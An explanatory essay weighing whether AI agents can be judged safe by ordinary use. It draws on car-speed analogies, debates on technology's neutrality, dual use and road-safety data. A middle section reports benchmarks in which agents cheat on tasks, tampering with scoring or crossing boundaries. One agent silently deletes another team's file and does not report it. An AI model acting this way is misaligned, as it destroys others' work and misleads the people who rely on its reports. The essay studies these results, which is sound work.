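# Cars, Speed and AI Agents: Can a Technology Be Judged Safe by Its Ordinary Use?

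## What does the comparison with cars and speed claim?

The same car is more dangerous at 115 miles per hour than at 30. A driver who misjudges a bend at 30 can usually brake in time, but the same mistake at 115 may well kill someone. AI systems that act on a person's behalf offer a similar choice. Someone can have such a system look after their email and show them every message before it goes out, or let it send messages on its own. If the system addresses a confidential reply to the wrong client, a person who checks every message can delete the draft, while a person who has stopped checking finds out from the client after it has been sent.

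Writers on AI have used the comparison with cars to argue about how to judge a technology whose danger depends on how people use it. Some argue that nobody condemns a family car for what it could do at top speed, and that AI should be judged the same way. Others answer that people want cars because they are fast and AI agents because they can work unsupervised, so a good record under close supervision is weak evidence about the kind of use people want.

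### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, files, a web browser or code, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may lack the information to fix it, and may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises its plan and carries on.

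A language model by itself only produces output, usually text. Engineers call the software around it the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, describes how the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness also applies permissions. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but need approval before it sends an invitation. Roughly, when the model proposes an action, the harness checks the permission and then runs the action, waits for the user or refuses, and the model uses the outcome to make its next proposal.

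The question "is the model safe?" is therefore incomplete, because a claim that an agent is safe applies to a particular combination of model, tools and permissions. Liu recalls an early demonstration in which putting the older model GPT-3.5 into a repeating loop raised its score on a coding test from 48.1 to 95.1 percent, with no change to the model itself. A well-behaved model can also do damage if it has a badly configured harness or far too much access. Anthropic notes that the same agent carries different stakes on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

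The part of that assembly that corresponds to speed is autonomy: how much an agent may do without a person approving or checking it. Autonomy differs from capability, which is what a technology can do at its limit, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and grades it by the role left to the user:

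- An *operator* makes the plan and calls on the agent for help.
- A *collaborator* shares both the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A *consultant* leaves the work to the agent and gives it feedback and direction.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step.
- An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

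A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. By contrast, the essay describes a hypothetical agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. This agent has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any means of hurting anyone, so autonomy resembles speed only when an agent has tools that can do damage.

### The two arguments

The ordinary-use argument holds that a technology is safe because its ordinary use, the way most people use it most of the time, does little harm. Applied to AI agents, it has five steps:

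1. Cars can kill, and they kill more easily the faster they go.
2. People nonetheless judge a car by normal driving, and not by the worst it could do at top speed.
3. An AI agent is like a car in this respect: its user sets how much it may do unchecked, and most users keep it within sensible limits.
4. Within those limits, AI agents do little harm.
5. So AI agents are safe.

The argument depends on premise 3. If users loosen the limits next year, premise 4 will still be true of this year but will no longer describe the agents people are using.

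The software architect Chris Richardson states the idea behind that premise in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026). He writes that his car can do about 150 miles per hour, but he never drives it that fast because it would often be dangerous, the law forbids it and traffic gets in the way. A team that uses an agent to write software can also choose to go slower than the agent allows. It can require a team member to understand each change before it goes into the product. It can treat the core logic of an application as a 25-mile-per-hour zone and let the agent work quickly through routine connecting code.

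Richardson uses "speed" to mean the rate at which a team generates and deploys code. This is not quite the same as autonomy, but the two are connected. People read code slowly, so above a certain rate the team accepts the agent's work unread, and the agent gains autonomy that nobody decided to grant. Richardson, who believes in restraint, also suspects that too few teams ask how fast they should let an agent go. That is awkward for premise 3, because drivers may be free to choose a sensible speed while many of them never think about it.

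The core-promise argument holds that restrained use cannot show a technology to be safe when people want it for the very feature that makes it dangerous:

1. Speed is what a car is for. People buy cars to get to places faster than they otherwise could.
2. Speed is also what makes a car dangerous.
3. So a record of slow driving does not test a car in the use for which people want it.
4. Autonomy is to an AI agent what speed is to a car: the feature people want it for, and the feature that makes it dangerous.
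5. So a record of closely supervised agents does not show that AI agents are safe.

The comparison depends mainly on premise 4. Anthropic, which sells agents, concedes much of it. The company writes that the autonomy that makes agents useful also creates new risks, because less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. It also writes that an agent that stopped at every possible question would lose most of its usefulness.

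*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives a reason to doubt the claim about what people want. According to the essay, capable models make effective agents at every level of autonomy, and more autonomy does not necessarily make an agent better. Someone learning a skill may prefer to stay the operator, and so may an expert whose mistakes would be serious. If enough people want agents of that kind, supervised use is part of what agents are for, and its record counts as evidence of their safety. Premise 1 is also too strong, because a car that never went above 30 would still be faster than walking and would keep its passengers dry. If speed is only a large part of what people pay for, the argument still holds, but its conclusion is weaker because slow driving tests some of the product.

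The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other. "AI agents are safe" is a judgment about the agents, whereas the core-promise argument ends with a criticism of the evidence. Someone could fully accept that criticism and still expect unsupervised agents to turn out well, but they would need some other reason to expect it.

### How far the comparison ranges

The comparison appears in blog posts, engineering essays and academic papers. It has no single original source, and writers do not all use it for the same purpose.

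Some use the car as a model of how trust grows. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Trust My Car More Than My AI Agent*, writes that he never decided to trust his car, but came to trust it by driving it for something like 100,000 kilometres. He uses an AI agent he built every day, and for some jobs he trusts it in the same way. Months ago, he stopped watching a script that renames files. On open-ended work with many steps, he describes himself as a new driver with both hands on the wheel. His reasoning is also based on ordinary use, but unlike the argument's four premises, it limits trust to the kind of task already done. Even after a hundred thousand uneventful file renamings, he would know very little about whether to trust an agent to negotiate with suppliers.

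In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare language models in general to cars. They argue that early carmakers pursued horsepower, and that cars became viable for society only once they had mirrors, seatbelts and crumple zones and drivers had to train. They conclude that AI can't be judged apart from the people using it, just as a car can't be judged apart from its driver. If so, a good safety record is partly due to the drivers and may not carry over to less careful ones.

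Fourrier, in *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?*, is more concerned with what cars did to cities. Planners rebuilt whole towns around cars, which made walking harder, and the web may change in a similar way as people rebuild it for AI. A count of crashes would not measure that sort of harm. Fourrier also says that people currently treat AI more like a bicycle, since they learn by using it and mostly hurt only themselves, but that agents are raising the risk to others.

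In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, Wittasek (2026), a fire-protection engineer, describes the car as if it were a new invention, listing only its harms. It killed 39,254 Americans in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians, and injured about 2.4 million more. Wittasek writes that anyone would reject such an invention, even though people already have cars.

### What "safe" can mean

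That pitch creates a problem for premise 2 of the ordinary-use argument. People live with cars, but whether they have found them safe depends on what "safe" means.

Every product carries some risk, though in everyday speech "safe" often means that no harm can come of a thing. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issue to people who draft safety standards, calls this everyday meaning a misunderstanding. It advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". If safety meant the absence of all possible harm, no car would be safe at any speed, no agent with access to an inbox would be safe, and there would be no point in looking at anyone's record.

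An ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is tolerable if society accepts it in a given context, based on its current values. Under the guide, whoever assesses a product identifies its likely users, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse (use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected). They then estimate the risk from each hazard and reduce any risk that is too high until it is tolerable. Ordinary use is therefore only part of the assessment.

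People can also merely accept a risk, in the sense that they carry on whether or not anyone has weighed it. The ISO/IEC guide does little to distinguish this from tolerable risk, since it treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates the two in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to review it and reduce it where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. HSE adds that people who learn of more than 5,000 traffic deaths a year take the figure as a warning to be careful but still use the roads.

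Wittasek's pitch retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi that distinguishes whether people accept a technology from whether it is safe. In *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law*, Calabresi (1985) describes a question he put to first-term law students. An evil deity offers the country a gift that will make life more pleasant. It can be anything they like, however greedy or idealistic, except that it cannot save lives (a condition Calabresi later drops). In return, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random every year, and they will die horribly. Almost all the students refuse, and are shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asks "what the difference is between this gift and the automobile", which by his figure killed some 55,000 people a year.

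One possible answer, that drivers choose their risk while the deity's victims do not, is weak because it does not cover the 7,080 people who died on foot. A better answer is that the deity demands a fixed number of lives, while engineers and legislators can reduce road deaths. Wittasek's total for 2024 is well below the number Calabresi gave his students. On this answer, the car is a tolerable risk in HSE's sense, one that people keep under review and keep reducing. But the fact that millions of people drive does not show that the risk meets this standard, since it would be just as true if nobody had ever tried to make driving less deadly.

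Premise 2 is right if "judge" means that people look at normal driving and go on buying cars, but that habit shows only that they accept cars. Critics of agents can also misunderstand what "safe" means. Proof that an unsupervised agent *could* do serious harm makes it unsafe only in the sense that everything is. Calling agents safe in the standards bodies' sense requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. That estimate has to cover the autonomy users will actually give their agents, which they can increase whenever they get tired of being asked for permission.

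## Does the danger lie in the technology or in the person who uses it?

If users decide how much an agent may do unchecked, it is natural to hold them responsible for what follows, just as people blame drivers rather than cars for speeding. Philosophers call the general form of this view the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only people's uses of a technology are good or bad, not the technology itself. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange, and the knife deserves neither blame nor credit.

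If the danger of an AI agent lay entirely with its users, the ordinary-use argument would be much stronger. A record of sensible use would be the right evidence for judging the agent's safety, and any harm caused by someone who loosened its limits would be evidence only about that person.

### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Engineers often take neutrality for granted, and most philosophers of technology reject it, but few people on either side have written out the case for it. Heyndels, a philosopher who has examined the debate, names one clear exception: Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. One of Pitt's critics, Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

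1. If a technology contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to find those values by examining it.
2. People cannot find values by examining a technology.
3. So a technology contains no values, or contains them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports step 2 with the blueprint of a bridge. The blueprint gives numbers for the bridge's height and the roadbed's depth, and Pitt asks how anyone could tell, on principle, that the height is a human value and the depth is only a measurement. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help either, since it consists of bricks and stone. Pitt adds that people see different things in the same object. A football stadium means prestige to a university's president and a possible career to a player, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

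The "trivial sense" in step 3 concerns the decisions behind a product. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by an established method or by a cheaper one with less evidence behind it. They have to weigh safety against cost, and the ceiling will reflect how much weight they gave each. Pitt accepts this but thinks it is true of every decision, not just those about technology.

He also argues that a person who chooses to use a machine to commit an act can't then blame the machine, because "machines don't make you do anything". In arguments about AI, this claim matters more than his others.

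### What Pitt's critics deny

Langdon Winner had already given a counterexample to step 2 in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads, built the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses to pass under. According to Winner, Moses did this to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the beaches. Winner found the value in the bridges by asking why anyone would build them so low. Historians have disputed the story, and Boaz Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument, so it is weak evidence about Moses, but it still illustrates what finding a value in an object would involve. The dividers on some city benches are a safer example, since it is hard to think of a reason for them unrelated to stopping people from sleeping there.

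Bruno Latour challenges Pitt's claim about choice, which assumes that users already know what they want when they pick up a tool. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour rejects both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people. He argues that a person holding a gun is a new combination, with aims that the person might never have formed without the gun. Boaz Miller is sympathetic but doubts that this proves much in general, because people's experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager had been like becoming a superhero.

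Miller denies both of Pitt's premises. Against step 1, he argues that a value can be present without anyone noticing it, and may be more effective that way. An open ban on Black visitors would probably have met with opposition, whereas few people object to the height of a bridge. Against step 2, he proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a function that involves that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. He also denies that the result is trivial, because objects outlast the opinions of the people who made them. Moses's bridges stayed low even after attitudes to race in America had changed a great deal.

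Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, disputes the conclusion about blame without addressing whether objects contain values. He defines neutrality as the claim that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users act out of ignorance or have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences that others could rightly condemn them for. He argues that this claim is false because inventions change how much money, time or effort it takes to do things.

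In Morrow's example, Iris loves musicals but lives three hours from New York, so she usually goes to her local theatre. A new high-speed train cuts the journey to an hour, and she starts going to Broadway. The train hasn't forced her or altered her tastes, but it has changed what she does. The same mechanism can lead decent people into harm in two ways:

- *Collective action problems.* With industrial equipment, each fishing boat gains by catching more, and no boat gains by holding back alone. The fish run out, and every crew ends up worse off.
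- *Short-sightedness.* Most people give too much weight to what they get now. Television made a passive evening at home more attractive, and people gave up pastimes that would have rewarded them more in the long run.

A defender of neutrality could say that selfishness and impatience are vices too. Morrow replies that hardly anyone would condemn a person for having them in ordinary amounts. He adds that the neutrality thesis is of little use if technology is neutral only among saints. He compares this defense to blaming the human body's susceptibility to poison for the harm a toxic insecticide does.

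Morrow and Miller mean different things by "neutral". Miller asks what a technology is for, while Morrow asks whether it takes bad people to make it do harm. They therefore treat the Nazi death camps differently. Miller, following the philosopher Eric Katz, regards the camps as evil by design and points to furnaces that engineers had modified to burn more bodies faster. On Morrow's definition, even the gas chambers might count as neutral, because nobody without vicious preferences would have built them. Morrow's question is more useful for judging a product's safety, because a risk assessor needs to know how often harm will occur, whether or not anyone is to blame.

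### A car that can do 150 miles per hour

Chris Richardson, a software architect, never drives his car at its top speed. This is good evidence for Pitt's claim about choice, because having a car that can go that fast has not made him drive it that fast.

Winner's low bridges are a poor match for this car, because a low bridge stops a bus whatever its driver wants, while a high top speed only lets a driver go fast. A car that could not go faster than 30 would be a closer parallel.

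Miller's test gives a mixed result for cars. Travelling at 150 arguably involves a value, since the driver puts arriving early above a margin of safety, and it requires a powerful engine. But there are other reasonable justifications for a powerful engine, such as climbing a hill with a full load or joining a motorway. Those justifications weaken as the top speed rises, and they hardly apply to a gear that is useful only above 130. So an ordinary family car doesn't clearly embody the value of speed, but a car with parts that serve no other purpose does. Miller offers his test only as a sufficient condition for embodying a value, so a car that fails it isn't necessarily neutral.

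Latour would ask whether a fast car changes what its driver wants. It may well do so for some people, though apparently not for Richardson. We can't answer the question from the experience of one driver or one soldier.

Morrow's argument fits the car best. A faster car lets a driver save ten minutes on a long trip by accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash. The time saved is certain and immediate, while the crash will probably never happen and might hurt someone else if it did, so a person who gives too much weight to the present will speed up. The collective problem also appears, because where most cars are doing 80, a driver who keeps to 60 loses time and does little to make the road safer, even if everyone would be better off at 60. The argument applies to the driver who goes a little too fast because the car makes it easy and everyone else is doing it. It does not excuse the far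 less common driver who goes through a town at 115, since Morrow counts recklessness as a vice.

Users of AI agents face a similar trade-off. Checking a step takes time, and any single check is unlikely to catch a mistake. A team that reads all of its agent's code will fall behind a rival that doesn't. Decent and fairly careful people could therefore give agents more autonomy than they would have agreed to as a group, so "most users are sensible" is less reassuring than it sounds.

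### Is safety a property of the model?

In AI, the best-known argument similar to the neutrality thesis comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked or answered about a model alone, because the answers depend on where and how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. A language model can write a persuasive email about an urgent deadline at work with nothing malicious in the text. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. To be certain that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. The same problem arises in bioengineering, because most of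 what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology. To be certain that a model would not help, a developer would have to make it refuse the whole subject. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

Their view is narrower than Pitt's. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They write mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task by cheating. That qualification matters for agents, because an agent can do damage while working for someone who means no harm.

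The claim about context has wide support. Participants in a 2025 workshop for the US National Science Foundation agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a disaster in another (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025). A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. People disagree about how much follows from this. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket statement. He argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system around it or the setting in which people use it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further in *On Good and Evil* (2023), calling it a mistake to argue that, because AI is neutral, lawmakers should regulate its uses and leave its design alone.

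Narayanan and Kapoor later broadened their position in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes AI as a "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They expect its benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, and they reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

The technology journalist Carl Franzen shares some of that outlook. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI itself. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs to fight back with. The first belief is a guess about how intelligence relates to values. Even if he is right, he compares only deliberate human malice with deliberate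 extermination by machines, and most of what could go wrong with an agent that handles someone's email is neither.

David Manheim argues from an engineering perspective in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that nobody can call a system safe until someone has specified what would count as unsafe. Cars have such specifications. If a developer has never written down what would count as a dangerous failure of an AI model, the claim "we tested it and it is safe" has no clear meaning.

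One commenter replied with the example of a metal rod that meets the safety standard for a particular part of a car. If nobody had written that standard, most people would say that the car with the same rod was exactly as safe, although fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish. The example separates whether a thing is safe from whether anyone has good grounds for saying so, and Manheim's title conflates the two. But the commenter also finds it hard to say what makes the rod safe. "Safe" seems to mean safe *for the purpose* of holding up that part of the car, and to check this an engineer needs a reasonable standard, which nobody has fully defined.

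The exchange supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since even a steel rod is safe only for some purpose. But it is also a problem for their slogan, because once an engineer has fixed the purpose and the load, whether the rod holds depends on the rod. Likewise, if someone gives several AI models the same job, any remaining differences must come from the models.

### The same tasks with different models

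In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of this kind. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

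Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that programmers' tools reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Every model was given the same tasks, so a gap of that size must come from how developers built and trained the models, not from the users. Rates also vary within a company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1, which suggests that a developer can bring the rate down. For this type of failure, then, safety is partly a property of the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor allow in their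 caveat about reward hacking. The comparison with cars is also weaker here, because cars differ in how well they brake, but no family car takes improper short cuts on most of its trips.

The percentages are less informative about harm. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to look for cheating, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 percent doesn't measure how often it cheats in real jobs. A run that games a score also counts the same as one that destroys a colleague's work. The margins are wide too. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain, though the gap between top and bottom is clear. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.) The US standards agency NIST gives a similar caution about its own counts of cheating, which it describes as detections by its current tool and not as an absolute claim about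 any model.

An experiment that holds the use fixed also can't measure how much the use matters. Other experiments varied it and found large effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five of the leading models it tested on cyber tasks.

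An agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it as well as on its instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could therefore cheat much more often in an office where it shares a record of work with other agents.

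Whether a model has cheated can depend on its instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested the "ability to play chess" of OpenAI's Astra model on a computer that also held a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant working out the moves by its own reasoning, the model used the program in none of 5 attempts. Five attempts are not many, but the contrast is sharp and supports Manheim's point. Until Hoang specified what would count as a failure, one could reasonably argue that the model had not failed.

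Both the model and how it is used matter. Gray Swan's spread and Dreadnode's come from different tasks, so we can't compare them to work out how much of the danger comes from the model and how much from its use.

### Dual use

Policymakers use the term "dual use" for technology that can serve good and bad ends. In export control, it originally described goods with both civilian and military applications. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, gave it a wider meaning that covers biology that can improve people's lives or help a terrorist. In one of the cases behind the report, scientists in Australia who hoped to control mice by making them infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice, and the published method might have helped someone alter smallpox in the same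 way. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit.

Philosophers then tried to define the dilemma. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007) described it as an ethical problem for researchers who intend only good but must either do work that others may use to kill or deprive people of its benefits. John Forge (2010) worried that the term "dual use" could cover almost anything, since people can misuse almost anything. He proposed applying it only to items whose main purpose is not weapons, and only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use the item to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Under that definition, fertilizer may be dual use, but a fast car being driven to work is not.

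The term entered AI law in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards. Developers had to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor considered rather arbitrary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

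Only two of the order's examples, weapons and cyberattacks, are dual use in the biologists' sense, because they require someone who wants them. The order also applies the label to a different sort of danger, that a model could evade human control even if its user didn't want it to.

Whether an attack on encryption does harm depends on who uses it and why. Suppose an AI model that is very good at mathematics finds a way to attack an encryption method. A spy could use the attack to read other people's messages, and an engineer could use it to decide which systems to replace. The same skill might also help the model prove that another method is secure.

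### Purpose, degree and delegation

The danger of a pathogen, a fast car or an AI agent depends on how people use it, but a different aspect of use matters in each case. With a pathogen, the danger depends largely on the user's purpose. With a car, it depends on how much of its speed the driver uses. With an agent, much depends on how many decisions the user delegates to it.

| Risk depends on | Example | What differs between the safer and the more dangerous use | Does dual use describe it? |
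|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A pathogen in a laboratory | Whether the user wants to cure or to kill | Yes |
| Degree | A car at 30 and at 115 miles per hour | How much of the car's speed the driver uses | No, the purpose can be the same |
| Delegation | An email agent with and without a person checking | How many steps a person decides or approves | No, the purpose can be the same |

Someone who drives to visit a parent at 115 has the same purpose as someone who makes the trip at 30. Likewise, a lawyer who lets an agent send messages unchecked wants the same thing as a lawyer who reads every draft. The concept of dual use separates good uses from bad ones by their purpose, so it can't distinguish the two drivers or the two lawyers. A rule against malicious use would not apply to the speeding driver or the trusting lawyer.

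Real cases mix purpose, degree and delegation. A pathogen can also escape from a laboratory where everyone means well. When a criminal hands a fraud over to an agent, both purpose and delegation add to the risk. The distinction is still useful for checking arguments. Franzen's fear is about purpose, and so are most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. The ordinary-use and core-promise arguments are about degree and delegation, so even a perfect defence against malicious users would not answer either of them.

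The analogy between speed and autonomy, which both arguments use, has a weak point. A well-meaning user can have too much of either, but a driver at 115 is still steering. A user who gives an agent more autonomy leaves more of the decisions to the agent.

### When the tool chooses the steps

Pitt's claim about choice was that a person chooses to use a machine to commit an act. Apply it to the build cache. The instruction was to free up space. Nobody chose to delete another team's file, and the person who gave the task may not have known that the file existed. Pitt could answer that the user chose to delegate, and should answer for that. This is fair if the user knew the risk. But few people who set an agent to work know whether it cheats in 1 run out of 100 or in 60, and on Morrow's definition harm done in ignorance doesn't show that a user has bad preferences. Some of the responsibility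 then seems to belong to whoever trained the model and could have measured the rate. (How the law divides it is a separate matter.)

The philosopher John Danaher writes that the view that technology is neutral is plausible as long as there are two parties, a person and a tool. It would be less plausible if technology had agency of its own and acted on its own preferences. He thought that AI was almost at that point, "but not quite". In another essay, for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he points to autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves.

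Others think that agents are still tools. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, call language models "plot extenders". They argue that a model carries forward a plan someone else started and, unlike a person, can't step back, see that the plan has become absurd and take responsibility for it. If they are right, it makes no sense to blame an agent, but it doesn't follow that the user chose what the agent did. An agent can be incapable of responsibility and still select which file to delete, and losing the file harms the team just as much whether or not the agent had preferences of its own.

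A taxi is a better comparison for an AI agent than a private car. The passenger asks to get to the airport quickly, and the driver chooses the lanes and the speed. The passenger has set the purpose and may have encouraged haste, but the danger depends a great deal on who is driving. With an AI agent, the developer supplies the same driver to every customer. *Science of Safe AI* notes that one bad driver causes less harm than a whole fleet of autonomous vehicles with the same fault in their decision-making.

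## How does a car's danger change with its speed, and does autonomy work the same way?

The ordinary-use and core-promise arguments both compare an agent's autonomy to a car's speed. Over decades, researchers have measured how the danger of driving on real roads grows with speed. If autonomy works the same way, their results suggest what to expect when people stop checking their agents.

### Energy and stopping distance

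A moving car has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Because the speed is squared, a car going twice as fast has four times the energy. At 115 miles per hour it has nearly 15 times as much as at 30. In a crash, the car, the people inside it and whatever it hits have to absorb that energy.

Speed also makes it harder to avoid the crash. During the driver's reaction time t, the car carries on at full speed and covers a distance of vt. The brakes then slow it at some rate a, which takes a further v²/2a. The stopping distance is the sum of the two:

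vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, roughly a hard stop on a dry road, the distances are:

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 28 m | 55 m | 83 m |
| 185 km/h (115 mph) | 51 m | 189 m | 240 m |

Suppose a child runs into the road 28 metres ahead. A driver at 50 km/h stops just in time, but a driver at 60 is still doing about 40 when the car reaches the child. A driver at 100 would hit the child at almost full speed even with better brakes, because the car covers nearly all of the 28 metres before the brakes come on.

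### What happens on real roads

The formula describes one driver and one obstacle. To find out how speed affects crashes in general, researchers compare the number of crashes on a road before and after its average speed changes. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed a formula for this, the Power Model:

crashes after / crashes before = (average speed after / average speed before)ˣ

Nilsson derived the exponent x from the laws of physics. It is 2 for all crashes that injure someone, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure, and 4 for those that kill. For a road with an average speed of 80 km/h and 100 fatal crashes over some period, the model predicts 146 fatal crashes if the average rises by a tenth, to 88 km/h (100 × 1.1⁴), and 66 if it falls by a tenth, to 72 km/h (100 × 0.9⁴). SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives a rule of thumb that a 10 percent change in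 average speed changes the number of fatal crashes by about 40 percent.

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, tested whether this still held for modern cars. They collected studies published after 2000 in which only the speed limit or its enforcement had changed, and left out studies of speed humps because a hump alters the road as well as the speed. This gave them 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, from roads with average speeds ranging from below 50 to above 120 km/h. Their best estimates of the exponent were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. The figure for deaths is consistent with Nilsson's, since he expected it to be above 4 because a faster crash can kill more people, but the figure for injury crashes is nearly double his.

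The exponential model fits the data about as well as the Power Model, but it relates deaths to the change in speed in km/h rather than to the percentage change. With the coefficient that Elvik and colleagues estimated, cutting the average speed by 10 km/h prevents about 55 percent of deaths whatever the starting speed. The Power Model with an exponent of 5.5 gives 44 percent for a cut from 100 to 90 km/h and 71 percent for a cut from 50 to 40 km/h.

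The two formulas differ far more at speeds that hardly anyone drives. If we extend both from 30 to 115 miles per hour, the Power Model predicts about 1,600 times as many deaths and the exponential model more than 50,000 times as many, and neither number is believable. Taken together, the few estimates from the fastest roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues thought this implausible and considered the results for roads at or below 95 km/h more reliable. So even for cars, good data about ordinary speeds does not establish how dangerous the top speed is.

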